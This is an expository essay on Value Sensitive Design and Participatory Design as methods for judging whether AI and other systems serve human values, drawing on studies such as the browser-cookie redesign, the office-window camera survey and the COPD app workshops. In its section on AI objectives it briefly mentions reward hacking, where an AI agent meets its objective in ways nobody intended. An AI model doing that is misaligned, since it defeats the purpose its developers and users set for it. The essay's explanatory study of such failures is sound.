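# Value Sensitive Design and Participatory Design as methods for evaluating whether an AI system serves human values

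## What the two design traditions are and what they evaluate

Value Sensitive Design (VSD) and Participatory Design (PD) are two traditions in computer system design. Batya Friedman and her colleagues in the United States started VSD in the 1990s to account for human values throughout the design of a technology. Researchers and trade unions in Scandinavia started PD about twenty years earlier so that the people who would have to live with a system could take part in designing it. Both traditions began as ways to design systems rather than to test finished products, but they are also relevant to finding out whether a system serves the people it affects. Technical tests can show that a system meets its specification without answering that question.

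In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning discuss an example from the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen, published in 1993. A program screens people who apply for unemployment benefit by asking them many personal questions and checking the answers for inconsistencies. The program might be easy to learn, behave consistently, recover well from errors and score near the top of any usability test. Some people would still find it unacceptable because of its effect on their privacy, and making it more usable would not change their minds. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had made a more general complaint in 1972, that people were asking "will it work?" instead of "is it good?"

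### Value Sensitive Design

In VSD, a value is whatever a person or group considers important in life. Friedman and colleagues give friendship, morning tea and clean air as examples, but their own work concentrates on values with moral weight, such as privacy, fairness, autonomy and informed consent. They defined VSD as accounting for human values in a "principled and comprehensive" manner. Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017) replaced "comprehensive" with "systematic" when they restated the definition in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*. That is a more modest aim and probably a wiser one, since nobody can show that they have thought of every value a system affects.

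Practitioners of VSD consider both direct stakeholders, who use a system or its output, and indirect stakeholders, who are affected by the system without using it. Computerised medical records are the standard example. Their designers have often focused on direct stakeholders (insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses) and paid too little attention to patients, who never log in but whose privacy is at stake.

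An experiment on office windows by Peter Kahn, Friedman and their colleagues shows what an evaluation can miss if it studies only a system's users. They compared people working beside a real window with people whose window was covered by a large screen showing the same view live, and with people who had only a blank covering. They measured heart rate, creativity and where people looked. In early results, participants looked at the screen as often as at the real window, but recovered better from mild stress when they looked at the real one for half a minute or more. The camera that fed the screen also filmed people in the plaza outside without their knowledge. The team surveyed 750 of these passers-by and interviewed 30 at length, and found that more women than men worried about their privacy.

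VSD consists of three kinds of investigation (conceptual, technical and empirical), which researchers repeat and interleave during a project. An early project on browser cookies used all three. A cookie is a small record that a website stores on a visitor's computer, often to recognise the visitor later. In 2000 the US Federal Trade Commission reported that 59% of the websites that collected identifying information neither told visitors nor asked for their consent. In a Harris poll of the same year, 88% of users wanted sites to ask for consent.

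In a conceptual investigation, researchers work out who stands to gain or lose, which values are at stake, and what each of those values means. Friedman, Edward Felten and their colleagues started from the Belmont Report, a set of American guidelines for protecting people who take part in research, and broke informed consent into five criteria:

- disclosure: the user receives accurate information about the likely harms and benefits;
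- comprehension: the user interprets that information correctly;
- voluntariness: nobody controls or coerces the choice;
- competence: the user has the mental, emotional and physical capacity to consent;
- agreement: the user has a clear opportunity to accept or decline, and can withdraw later.

A technical investigation studies the technology itself. In its first form, it examines how existing mechanisms help or hinder a value. The team assessed Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer against the five criteria, stage by stage, over five years from 1995. The browsers improved during that time, making cookies more visible and giving users more options. As of 1999, however, neither browser gave users information about the harm or benefit a particular cookie might bring. Internet Explorer users who wanted no third-party cookies (those from a site other than the one on the screen) had to decline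 them one at a time. The default was still to accept all cookies, as it had been in 1995.

The second form of technical investigation is building a better system. The team redesigned Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape's browser, and added a sidebar that listed each cookie as it arrived, with third-party cookies in red and the rest in green. Users could click an entry to learn about that cookie and manage it.

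Empirical investigations study the people involved, using any social science method, such as interviews, surveys, experiments or observation. Here the team evaluated its redesign while still building it, and learned that frequent requests for consent can undermine consent. Users who are asked many trivial questions may have stopped paying attention by the time an important one arrives, or may start to accept and decline by habit. A browser that interrupted its user over every cookie could have done well on the original five criteria, so the team added a sixth, minimal distraction, and revised the browser.

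### Participatory Design

PD came out of an argument about power at work. In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union, the largest in the country, decided to study new technology from the workers' side. The project ran from January 1971 to the summer of 1973, with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard. *The Trade Unions* (Nygaard and Bergo, 1975) describes it as the first major research project that a Norwegian union conducted without the employers. Its results included textbooks, vocational training on technology, and technology agreements. According to *Participatory Design* (Kuhn and Winograd, 1996), Nygaard also worked with union leaders and members towards a national agreement on the unions' right to take part in decisions about how workplace technology was designed and deployed. A Swedish project, DEMOS, followed in 1975 and a Danish one, DUE, in 1977.

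Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1994), in *User Participation*, return to three reasons for involving users in design that two Scandinavian researchers gave in 1977. Users know things about the work that designers need to know. Users who take part form realistic expectations and resist the change less. Members of an organisation also have a right to participate in decisions that are likely to affect their work. A manager who cares only about getting a working product could readily accept the first two reasons. The third is political, and many of the Scandinavian projects were based on it.

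In *Scandinavian Design*, Ehn, who worked on DEMOS and its successor UTOPIA, argues that workers and management want different things from a new system, and that these conflicts are not misunderstandings that good analysis can clear up. The researchers deliberately sided with the workers. They treated democratic participation as a goal of the design, alongside productivity and product quality. They also claimed that systems turn out better when skilled users help design them, but their case for democratic participation does not depend on this.

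Sweden's Joint Regulation Act of 1977 required employers to negotiate with the local union before making major changes in production, but the employer still decided if the two sides could not agree. Ehn reports considerable disappointment among union members, many of whom had seen the act as the decisive step.

### Where the two part ways

*Designing for Human Values in an Urban Simulation System* (Borning, Friedman and Kahn, 2004) compares Value Sensitive Design (VSD) with Participatory Design. All three worked on VSD, so the comparison is made from that side, though it gives Participatory Design considerable credit. They write that both traditions have a substantive concern with human values and ethics that goes beyond usability.

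Borning and colleagues write that PD developed within single organisations, or groups of organisations in one line of business, in countries with codetermination laws and a fairly homogeneous culture. Friedman and her colleagues meant VSD for homes, schools and public life as well as workplaces. PD traditionally considers the workers and managers of the organisation that will have the system, while VSD also considers outsiders from the start. Borning and colleagues give the example of UrbanSim, their own program for simulating how a metropolitan region might grow over twenty years or more. Traditional PD would consider the staff, managers and elected officials of the regional planning agencies, and VSD would add residents, neighbourhood associations and advocacy groups.

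The grounds on which a value counts matter more for evaluation. Borning and colleagues write that VSD ultimately appeals to "the standing of the values at stake", moral values above all, with support from psychological research on how people understand those values. The UrbanSim team acted on this by committing the program to fairness, accountability and democracy before it began interviewing stakeholder groups. Stakeholders could argue for property rights, affordable housing and short commutes, but the program was not to favour any of these in advance. It seems to follow that a moral value keeps its claim on a design even when participants are indifferent to it, though Borning and colleagues do not put it so bluntly.

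Participatory Design (PD) puts democratic control first. Participation, workplace democracy and fairness within the organisation are part of the method, and its practitioners have techniques for evening out power between workers and managers during the design process. The participants decide which other values matter.

Suppose a hospital tries out a new charting system that the doctors and nurses like and approve, but that leaves patients' psychiatric histories open to everyone on the ward. A VSD evaluator would count that against the system whatever the staff thought, while a PD evaluator following the tradition's original form would report the staff's approval. Including the patients would narrow this disagreement, and Borning and colleagues acknowledge that PD has often broadened participation as it developed. But if patients and staff together decided that they did not mind, a VSD evaluator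 would still have grounds to object, and it is hard to see what grounds a PD evaluator would have. The two approaches can also disagree if outside experts build a system that serves every value on their list without giving anyone on the ward a say. A PD evaluator would object to that exclusion, but a VSD evaluator could do so only if participation or autonomy were on the list.

Borning and colleagues identify a weakness in each position. Appealing to the standing of a value may fail against economic and political power, though they hope VSD will at least produce alternative designs that citizens' groups and parties can use in debate. PD relied on Scandinavian law and a shared culture. Designers elsewhere have adopted its techniques, such as rough prototypes, but often dropped its commitment to workplace democracy. Even in Scandinavia, PD could favour the people who took part. Bjerknes and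 Bratteteig charge that UTOPIA, a project with graphical workers, strengthened one skilled trade at the expense of women and unskilled men in the same shops.

### Intended, embodied and realised values

After settling whose values count, the evaluator must specify what is being evaluated. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel distinguishes intended, embodied and realised values. Intended values are those the designers meant to serve, and realised values are those the system serves in use. A system embodies a value if its designers designed it for that value and if, because of that design, using the system properly tends to bring the value about.

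In Van de Poel's examples, a sea dike embodies safety because engineers build dikes to prevent flooding and dikes do prevent it. A badly designed pacemaker fails to deliver the well-being its makers intended, so it does not embody human well-being. A bread knife can kill, but nobody designed it for killing, so its use in a murder doesn't show what values it embodies.

Intentions are the easiest thing to check but the weakest evidence about an AI system, since even the best intentions can lead to a useless product. Realised values show only once the system is running, by which time people may have come to harm. They also depend partly on factors outside the system. For example, one fatal crash does not establish that a self-driving car is unsafe, because misuse or a freak event may have caused it. Van de Poel therefore prefers to assess embodied values, which an evaluator can in principle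 do before release.

Van de Poel's account has trouble with harms that nobody intended but that keep happening. A recommender system, which picks what a person sees next, may steadily push people into echo chambers although its designers wanted only to serve customers. By his definition, the system does not embody that harm. He answers that once a harm is systematic, the designers have an obligation to design against it, and if they leave the system unchanged, it fails to embody the opposite value. An evaluator can report the recurring harm without deciding whether the system embodies it.

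Friedman and colleagues hold a similar middle position about where values reside. A technology's features make some values easier to serve and others harder, but which values it serves also depends on its users' goals. An online calendar that shows everyone's appointments in detail makes accountability easy and privacy difficult, whatever its makers intended.

In AI the three often differ. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two conferences on AI and society, AIES and FAccT, reports a significant gap between them. Among the intended values in those papers, transparency had the highest count at 26, compared with 19 for fairness and 12 for accountability. For example, developers add explanations so that people can understand a system and judge how far to trust it, but according to Ferrario and Loi (2022), cited in the review, explanations may instead foster an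 unjustified belief that the system is trustworthy. Van de Poel adds a worry particular to AI. A system that keeps adapting after release can lose a value that it embodied at first, so a favourable finding may go out of date.

### What an AI system's objective is

Designers build their intentions for a dike into its concrete and their intentions for a calendar into its menus. In many AI systems, they express their intentions more narrowly, through an objective, which is the quantity that developers train or set the system to maximise, along with any constraints on it. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024), which agrees with van de Poel on the main point, argues that AI systems embody values through their objectives and through the behaviour they learn in pursuing them.

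Suppose that a benefits office wants a machine-learning model to do the screening in Nielsen's example. Its developers might choose the objective of catching as many fraudulent claims as possible while wrongly stopping no more than one honest claim in a hundred. Training then adjusts the model to score higher on this objective. The public also wants people in need to get their money on time, nobody to have to disclose their private life to a computer, and anyone wrongly stopped to be able to get the mistake corrected. The objective covers honest claimants only by limiting the percentage who are wrongly stopped, and it doesn't measure privacy or whether mistakes can be corrected. The model also has to learn what fraud is from claims that past investigators marked as fraudulent. If they looked harder in some neighbourhoods than in others, it will learn partly where they looked.

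Developers can sometimes improve a system's objective by writing in the missing values, but *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) explains why this is hard. Developers who write values as rules must foresee every relevant condition and decide in advance which value wins when two conflict. If they instead use a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes, the system can trade one value against another, but someone has to assign numbers to things that are hard to quantify. Even when the formula looks right, an AI agent may find ingenious ways to achieve its objective that differ from what anyone intended, which *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* describes as "reward-hacking".

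An AI system's objective is nearly always a stand-in for what people want, so a high score shows only that the system does well on the stand-in. To learn whether the system gives people what they want, an evaluator needs evidence from outside the objective, and the obvious source is the people the system affects.

### From guiding a design to judging one

VSD and PD offer ways to get that evidence, but their founders made them for designers. The first feature Friedman and colleagues claim for VSD is that it is proactive, a way to influence a technology early and throughout its design. Bjerknes and Bratteteig define user participation as a set of methods for involving future users in design decisions. Anyone who applies either tradition to an existing system that other people built is extending the tradition and needs to justify doing so.

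Much of the case for using VSD as an evaluation method is already in its literature. Friedman and colleagues say that evaluating a design's success often requires empirical investigations, and the browser study judged two companies' existing products against explicit criteria. In *Cookies and web browser design*, Millett, Friedman and Felten specify six problems from that analysis and offer a remedy for them. More recently, in *Developing Public Values Based AI Systems Using Value Sensitive Design*, Slingerland, Ongena and van Steenbergen propose using VSD both to build public values into government AI and to validate that they are present, but this is a research plan with no results yet.

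The browser study produced a list of faults but did not set a standard for how much informed consent would be enough. Value Sensitive Design's *About VSD* describes a commitment to "progress (not perfection)", which suits a designer who will release another version next year. A hospital that must decide soon whether to switch a system on needs a minimum standard to judge it against. The team was also not always independent of what it evaluated. It judged other people's work when it analysed Netscape and Internet Explorer, but its own when it turned to its version of Mozilla. Designers who want to improve a draft can accept that, but someone who has to rely on the verdict may not.

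PD is harder to use for evaluation. If its purpose is to give workers a right to take part in decisions, asking for their opinion after management has decided defeats that purpose. Bjerknes and Bratteteig warn that when an organisation is unwilling to act on the results, a participatory process becomes a pleasant experiment for the participants, and its democratic ideals become an illusion. The same would be true of a participatory evaluation whose results nobody has to act on.

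Yet PD arguably started with appraising other people's systems. The metalworkers' project of 1971 gave union members textbooks, training and agreements, all of which help people assess a system that an employer wants to introduce and bargain over it. That was a form of evaluation, and its use to the workers depended on what they could do with the findings. An evaluation in this tradition would therefore need to come with some power to refuse, change or delay the system, and even the Swedish act of 1977 gave the unions only part of that power.

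## Identifying the people affected and what they value

To gather evidence from the people a system affects, an evaluator first has to identify them. In VSD, the evaluator lists the direct and indirect stakeholders, writes down how each group might gain or lose from the system, names the values behind those gains and losses, and then interviews or surveys people to check whether the list is right. Friedman and colleagues describe tools for each of these steps in their 2017 survey of 14 VSD methods.

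### Listing the stakeholders

Stakeholder analysis begins with a list of the individuals, groups, institutions and societies that a technology might reasonably affect. People go on the list by role, so the same person can appear twice. An urban planner who runs UrbanSim at work is a direct stakeholder, and she is also an indirect one if she lives in the region she is planning for.

Direct stakeholders are usually easy to find, but indirect ones can be hard to spot, and there may be no obvious place to stop listing them. Bus drivers, for example, were important indirect stakeholders in a phone app for bus passengers. The survey's rule of thumb is to write down as many indirect groups as possible. The evaluator then prioritizes groups that the system affects strongly, especially where a moral issue is involved, and large groups that it affects somewhat.

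The evaluator also has to give a reason for including or leaving out each group, because readers can dispute an omission only if they know about it. But a rule of thumb and a written reason don't amount to a method. The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits complained in *What Values in Design?* (2011) that VSD had no clear way of identifying stakeholders. Six years later, Friedman and colleagues still counted this among the areas most in need of new methods, particularly for justifying the exclusion of some indirect stakeholders.

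Even when a group is on the list, its members may not be able to speak freely. Workers on an assembly line may have little control over a system and good reason not to criticise it in front of a manager, so the survey recommends making it as safe as possible for them to participate. An advocate has to represent people who lack the capacity to take part.

### From harms to values

The next step is to list the likely harms and benefits for each group and identify the value each one involves. This is sometimes obvious, as when the harm is an invasion of privacy, but other cases take more thought. A robot that gives someone companionship supports that person's psychological welfare, but it may also raise questions about identity, accountability and whether the robot counts as a moral person. Each important value then needs a working definition a few sentences long, which often draws on philosophy.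 The browser team's criteria for informed consent are an example of such a definition.

Value source analysis separates the values that a project has openly agreed to support from the designers' personal values and those of the stakeholders. UrbanSim's designers leaned towards protecting the environment, so the team scheduled periodic design reviews to check that it was keeping its commitment to even-handedness.

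Friedman and colleagues note that a project's declared values can also serve as criteria for evaluating it. This gives an outside evaluator a standard that the developers have already accepted, but it helps little if they declared the wrong values or very few. Evaluators also have values, and according to the survey, researchers should describe their background and position. One team, working in Rwanda with recorded interviews about the tribunal that followed the genocide, described its members' nationalities, professions and experience in the region, and stated that it was independent of the Rwandan government, the tribunal and the United Nations.

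### Asking people

The evaluator could do all of this at a desk and still be wrong about what people care about. The main way to find out is the value-oriented interview. It is semi-structured, meaning the interviewer prepares questions but can follow up on whatever comes up. The interviewer typically asks whether it is "all right or not all right" that a technology has some feature, and then why. To explore a value tension, the interviewer can describe two people who disagree about the system and ask whose view is closer to the participant's own.

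Asking "why?" twice can clarify what a person values. The survey gives the hypothetical example of an older person who dislikes a video system that lets relatives check on her at home. Asked why, she says that she doesn't mind her family knowing she has visitors, since it stops them worrying, but she doesn't want them to know who the visitors are. Asked why again, she explains that she might have a new friend, which is none of their business. The first answer shows that she partly shares her family's concern for her well-being. The second shows what she means by privacy, so a designer could have the system report that someone has visited without showing who.

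Friedman and colleagues advise against relying on direct questions such as "What is privacy?", because people have concepts that they cannot easily describe. Asking about a concrete situation and varying it usually works better. A study of online public records asked people how comfortable they would be with searches by state, city, neighbourhood, home address and name. Researchers have also asked people to draw. In one study, a participant sketched a secure web connection as encryption protecting information in transit, while another sketched it as a secure boundary around a place on the web. Both might report in a survey that they value security, while expecting different things from a browser.

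### The watcher and the watched

The office-window experiment, which used a camera on a university building above a public plaza, included one of the fullest investigations of this kind. In *The Watcher and the Watched*, Friedman, Kahn and colleagues (2006) asked both the people who watched the video and the people who were filmed what they thought of the camera.

In their survey of 750 passers-by, the level of concern depended heavily on the question. Only 22% said that the display violated their privacy. But when they also asked whether it was all right for the picture to appear in each of seven places, from an office in the building to millions of homes around the world, 55% objected to at least one. An evaluator who asked only the direct question would have reported that about a fifth of people had a concern, when over half did.

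The team then interviewed 120 people, half of them women, in four groups of 30. One group was in the plaza and the other three sat in the office. One office group looked at the working screen, another looked at the real window, and the third looked at a covered window. The last two groups had to imagine the screen. The table gives the percentage of the working-screen group and of the plaza group who said that a display was "not all right".

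| Where the picture appears | Men watching | Women watching | Men in the plaza | Women in the plaza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office with a window, same building | 0 | 27 | 27 | 33 |
| One apartment half a mile away | 0 | 53 | 21 | 47 |
| Thousands of homes in the city | 7 | 47 | 27 | 50 |
| Millions of homes worldwide | 0 | 47 | 40 | 50 |

Women objected about equally often whether they were being filmed or watching the screen. Men hardly objected at all when they were watching the screen. Each column covers only 15 people, so 7% is one man. A user test of the screen with male office workers would have found almost nothing wrong with it.

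The men who only imagined the screen did not share this indifference. Between 33% and 53% of them objected to displays outside the building, much like the men in the plaza. Imagining a pleasant view evidently affects people's judgments differently from having one, which is a problem for anyone who wants to evaluate a system before it exists.

The interviewers also asked for reasons, which the team sorted into ten categories. A second person recoded a fifth of the interviews and largely agreed with the original coding. People who objected appealed to informed consent more often than to privacy itself (38% versus 29%, averaged over the groups), and many were bothered mainly because nobody had told them about the camera. The team did not run significance tests on the reasons because the numbers were too small.

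The reasons also help explain why, among people who approved of some displays but not others, more objected to a display in a single apartment near the campus (80%) than in thousands of homes in the city (66%). Friedman and colleagues suggest that people felt safer if more viewers could help them in an emergency. One participant found a lone viewer nearby creepy because the viewer could come down to the plaza.

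The team concedes that its questions drew attention to privacy and away from benefits such as security, so the level of concern it found may be an upper bound. It had tried to limit this effect by leaving privacy out of its recruitment and opening questions. Also, 90% of the people it interviewed were aged 18 to 25, and all the work took place on one campus. The University of Washington's *When it comes to privacy, gender matters* (2006) reports that the researchers found a similar pattern in a follow-up study in Stockholm.

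The difference between men and women is probably the more robust finding, since both groups answered the same questions. A list of stakeholders by role would not show this difference, because "passer-by" covers both. The team searched 1,574 papers on human-computer interaction from 2000 to 2004 and found 32 with empirical results on privacy, none of which compared men with women.

### Two medical AI systems

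AI researchers have begun to use the same steps. In *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values*, a 2025 AIES conference paper, Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues used an app called Aerial to try out a method for finding and specifying values in workshops. Aerial is for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease whose flare-ups can put patients in hospital. It estimates the risk of a flare-up from a questionnaire and readings of blood oxygen, lung function and temperature, then gives advice ranging from breathing exercises to contacting a health professional immediately. If the app sends people to the doctor too readily, it will burden the health service, but if it sends them too late, patients may suffer.

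The researchers started with a focus group of a general practitioner, a GP's assistant, a pharmacist and two patients. The group's main concern was responsibility, so the researchers wrote three short scenarios about it. Three other people then discussed the scenarios for two hours. Each first spent five minutes writing down their thoughts alone, so that the most confident speaker would not set the direction of the discussion.

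Participants discussed whether the app should take smoking into account. One thought that smokers would hide the habit if they felt judged, and that they had a right to keep it private. Another replied that an app that ignored smoking would relieve symptoms without addressing their cause. The researchers drew ten values from the transcripts and notes: trustworthiness, patient autonomy, patient well-being, sustainable healthcare, responsibility, pressure on healthcare, privacy, transparency, fairness and tradition.

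These ten values are weak evidence about what people with COPD want. The three participants came from the researchers' own institute and took part because they were available. They found it hard to name values and mostly told stories and gave examples. The facilitator translated these into value terms and checked them with the participants where possible, and the researchers categorised the rest afterwards. Ziegfeld and colleagues set out to show only that the format can produce a list, which it did, and they call for tests with more representative participants.

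For a second workshop, the researchers recruited a pharmacist, a paediatric nurse and a rehabilitation doctor who also has COPD. They had used the literature to break three of the ten values down into measurable factors, such as pain and stress. The participants chose the factors that should matter most and used coloured chips on a board to mark which advice would be acceptable at each level. They pointed out that pain is usually less relevant in COPD and added shortness of breath, a frequent symptom missing from the researchers' list. They also agreed that a shortage of staff should not affect the app's advice, although "pressure on healthcare" was one of the three values they had been given.

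In paediatric emergency care, the problem starts earlier, with the choice of whom to ask. Some hospitals now record the resuscitation of children so that AI systems can document what happened, assess the team and learn to predict outcomes. In *Who Is in the Room?*, De Masi, Manzano and colleagues (2026) argue that engineers, researchers and institutions have dominated the discussion of these systems, while clinicians, parents and children have mostly had no part in it. Their position paper draws on existing research and includes no new interviews or surveys.

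The research they collect suggests that each missing group has something different at stake. Some parents find live video of their child's care reassuring, but it can also cause anxiety and bring back the trauma. About half of surveyed physicians oppose recording clinical encounters, and mention fear of lawsuits. Hardly anyone has studied how recording affects the children, who may grow up knowing that a hospital still holds the footage and may have used it to train an algorithm.

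Leaving out the clinicians can also hide a technical fault. People behave differently when watched. In one study that De Masi and colleagues cite, hospital staff cleaned their hands 3.75 times an hour under observation and 1.48 times otherwise. If recording has a similar effect in an emergency room, a model trained on the footage will learn how staff act on camera. Testing the model on similar footage would not reveal this, but the staff could probably have told the developers.

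The list of stakeholders also depends on how a recording is used later. The same footage may be used for medical records, debriefing the team, training other staff and developing algorithms, and a parent might accept some of these uses and refuse others. Since nobody can ask for meaningful consent during a resuscitation, De Masi and colleagues propose that the hospital contact the family within 48 hours and let them decide on each use separately. Until then the most restrictive settings would apply.

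They also cite a review suggesting that this neglect is common. Of the 819 articles on VSD, AI and healthcare screened for the review, only nine engaged meaningfully with VSD. Most of the nine dealt with individual-level values, such as trust and autonomy, and largely neglected equity, justice and institutional accountability. So even researchers who ask about values may ask about only a narrow set.

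### The dispute over lists of values

Critics of VSD had made a related complaint years earlier. An early statement of the approach, *Value Sensitive Design*, opens with "enduring human values" that researchers had already studied, including privacy, property, physical welfare, freedom from bias, autonomy, informed consent and trust. Friedman and her colleagues then gave designers a list of values that often matter in computer systems.

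Christopher Le Dantec, Erika Poole and Susan Wyche objected to this in *Values as Lived Experience* (2009). They argued that a ready-made classification favours the values it contains over those that people in a particular place would express for themselves. They also criticised the usual practice of defining values before meeting the people affected, and the lack of guidance on empirical tools. They wanted researchers to discover values locally, and presented three field studies as examples.

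Designers can know that people value safety without knowing what would make them safer. Friedman and colleagues' survey describes a project in which researchers asked homeless young people to write a story about how a mobile phone could help to keep a homeless young person safe. One participant wrote that he would use his phone to record police officers who harassed him. Another thought that phones don't keep people safe, since anyone who calls the police about a crime might get beaten up later for it. Almost any list of values would include safety, but a designer who had only the list might well have built a button for calling the police, unaware of these concerns.

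The reply came partly from inside VSD. Borning and Muller (2012), in *Next steps for value sensitive design*, accept that VSD "overclaims" in ways that have put people off using it. They propose that VSD should moderate its position that some values are universal, and that anyone who publishes a list of values should put it in context. They also propose that reports should give more room to participants' voices and make it clearer who the researchers are and where they stand.

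The 2017 survey, which Borning co-wrote, addresses some of this. It recommends that researchers describe themselves, as the team in Rwanda did, and gives arguments for and against using lists of values. A list helps newcomers get started and makes it easier to justify spending time on values in a workplace where that is unusual. But it is bound to be incomplete, and people can misuse it to promote the values on it over others that matter just as much.

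The COPD workshops offer evidence both for and against using prepared lists. Participants who struggled to name values said that a printed list of common healthcare values sometimes helped them. But the list of factors from the literature lacked shortness of breath, and the researchers discovered this only because they had also provided blank cards. It seems sensible to let people talk first and then use a list to check for gaps. That wouldn't fully address the concern raised by Le Dantec and colleagues, since someone still has to decide whether a story about smoking is about privacy or fairness, but the participants would be there to object.

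### Stated values and justified values

Manders-Huits raises a different objection, which would apply even if the interviews were perfect. Finding out what people value is empirical work, and it can't settle the moral question of whether a system ought to serve those values. She warns that VSD risks the naturalistic fallacy, which here means treating the fact that people value something as proof that it is valuable. She adds that VSD has no explicit ethical theory for deciding between conflicting values.

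In the camera study, hardly any of the men in front of the screen objected to it, but that gives the women in the plaza no reason to accept being filmed. The COPD workshop is a harder case. Three health professionals agreed that a shortage of staff should not limit the advice a patient gets. Many people would find that humane, but if doctors are scarce, somebody who was not in the workshop will wait longer, so the professionals' agreement can't show whether the rule is fair.

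Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren take the argument further in *Why Value Sensitive Design Needs Ethical Commitments* (2018). They argue that practitioners who don't commit to an ethical theory cannot tell genuine moral values from mere preferences, and may attend to a set of values that has no guiding principle or limit. They recommend a mid-level theory, whose principles are more specific than those of a grand theory such as utilitarianism but general enough to cover many cases. The principles of medical ethics (respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice) are at about this level. An evaluator of Aerial who adopted them would have to ask about the patients waiting elsewhere, regardless of what the workshop had agreed.

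This remedy invites the objection that Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche made, because a set of principles is itself a short list of values chosen before anyone has spoken to a stakeholder. They think that VSD involves too little listening, while Manders-Huits thinks that listening cannot be enough, and both can be right. A theory can give evaluators a reason to override what people say, but evaluators won't learn from it that a phone call to the police may get someone beaten up. Adopting a theory also doesn't end the disagreement, because stakeholders may reject it and its principles may conflict.

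An evaluator can reduce the problem by reporting separately what people said, the reasons they gave, and the evaluator's own judgement of those reasons. "Nobody told me about the camera" is a reason that others can assess, and it matters even if few people give it. "It's fun to watch people" is a weaker reason when the people on the screen don't know they're being watched. This is more useful than a vote count, but the evaluator still has to explain why one reason is weaker, and that takes some moral theory, even if unstated.

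In experiments by Kathrin Bednar and Sarah Spiekermann, participants considered digital products using questions from utilitarianism (which looks at consequences), virtue ethics (which looks at character) and duty ethics. These questions brought out a wider range of values than ordinary product planning did. That is a good reason to use them alongside interviews, particularly to find effects that stakeholders may not think of, such as how a product affects its users' character over many years. But this method uses moral theory to identify more values, whereas Manders-Huits, Jacobs and Huldtgren want it to help decide which values a system should serve.

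## How users judge a design by helping to make it

Interviews and discussion groups collect what people can put into words, but people who are good at a job often can't say how they do it. In the early 1980s, researchers in Sweden and Denmark ran into this problem on UTOPIA, a project to design newspaper software with typographers, who arranged the text, headlines and pictures on each page. The researchers started with interviews, diagrams of information flows and written descriptions of the future system. Ehn, who led the project, reports that these were not very successful.

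The typographers could name their tools and list the steps in order: pick up the body text with the knife, place it at the bottom of its area, adjust it to the line. But they couldn't explain how to handle the knife, and they could explain good layout only by showing good and bad pages. Ehn cites the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's comparison between knowing the height of Mont Blanc, which a person can state, and knowing how a clarinet sounds, which a person may be unable to describe. Interviews had given the designers the knowledge that typographers could put into words, but to design the software they also needed the knowledge that typographers couldn't.

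PD gets around this by having people do their work with a stand-in for the new system. Someone skilled at laying out pages normally pays attention to the page, not the knife. Susanne Bødker, another UTOPIA researcher, described computer users as likewise acting through a program on something else. When the tool doesn't fit the job, the user's attention shifts to the tool and the work stops. PD researchers call this a breakdown and treat it as evidence about the design. It shows a particular fault at a particular moment in a task, even if the user had no opinion about it beforehand.

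### From complaints to prototypes

Before any design exists, a group can hold a future workshop. The writer Robert Jungk developed the format for citizens who wanted a say in public planning, and PD researchers later brought it into workplaces. People who share a problem meet with a facilitator. They first criticise the present situation in short statements, which the facilitator writes on the wall, and sort the complaints into themes. Next they turn the complaints into wishes and imagine a workplace where money, technology and management set no limits. Finally they ask which parts of the fantasy they could achieve, what stands in the way and who will do what. They leave with a plan and, more usefully for an evaluator, with criteria in their own terms, though they have not yet tested anything against them.

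Ehn (1992), in *Setting the Stage for Design as Action*, explains that later projects added future workshops and role play because most users found design work boring and some stopped taking part. This can bias the evidence as well as hurt morale, since the users who stay to the end may be unusually interested in computers.

A mock-up session needs people who do the job, a realistic task and some cheap materials. UTOPIA's laboratory had wooden mice, paper menus, and sequences of colour slides that simulated the steps of the work. A typographer would make up a page on the mock-up. He could tell the designers that he needed a bigger screen to see two facing pages at once, or demonstrate what he meant by "cropping a picture". He could also find that one version of the tool let him produce a well-balanced page and another did not. The designers could build a technical limit into the mock-up so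 that he could feel its effect. The group then changed the mock-up and tried again. A session like this produces a revised mock-up and a list of requirements that participants can trace back to something they tried to do.

The best-known mock-up was an empty cardboard box labeled "desktop laser printer." In 1982, when it was used, such printers existed only in advanced research laboratories, and typographers had never heard of them. The box reminded them of the proof machine they had used in the days of lead type, so they could work out where a printer would fit into their workday. But it showed them hardly anything about the printer itself, such as whether it would jam or print badly. This limit is more serious when a mock-up stands in for an AI system whose mistakes matter.

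How finished a mock-up looks also affects what people discuss. Brandt (2007), in *How tangible mock-ups support design collaboration*, found that a very detailed mock-up led to a more focused conversation about a narrower range of issues, while one with few details brought up different issues. An evaluator who shows people only a polished demonstration is probably limiting what they will talk about.

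Cooperative prototyping, a term from Bødker and Kaj Grønbæk, replaces the cardboard with a rough program that runs. Users bring cases from their own work, whereas in conventional prototype tests they often perform tasks that the designers have contrived to check particular parts of the system. The designers sit next to them. Bødker and Grønbæk worked this way with dental assistants on a computerised patient record. The user works through a case until something goes wrong, then discusses with the designers whether the fault lies in the program or in the designers' idea of the job. If the change is small, the designers make it on the spot and the user carries on. They note larger changes for the next version. The user's second attempt tests the designers' explanation of the breakdown. If the user gets stuck again at the same place, the designers had misunderstood the problem.

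### The UTOPIA project

UTOPIA grew out of disappointment with earlier union projects, which had given workers some influence over how employers introduced computers. The available technology often ruled out what the workers wanted. In *Designing Democracy*, the historian Lundin (2011) describes the new project as a change from a defensive to an offensive strategy. The unions would develop an alternative themselves instead of bargaining over the effects of other people's systems.

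The Nordic Graphic Workers' Union started the project in 1981 with researchers from Stockholm and Aarhus. *Co-operative Design*, a retrospective by Bødker, Ehn and two others involved, counts five union members among the participants. Lundin puts the whole group at about fifteen. Most of the money came from two Swedish public bodies, the Centre for Working Life and the National Board for Technical Development. The state-owned company Liber, which was already developing a text and image system called TIPS, cooperated with the project, as did *Aftonbladet*, a Social Democratic newspaper in Stockholm.

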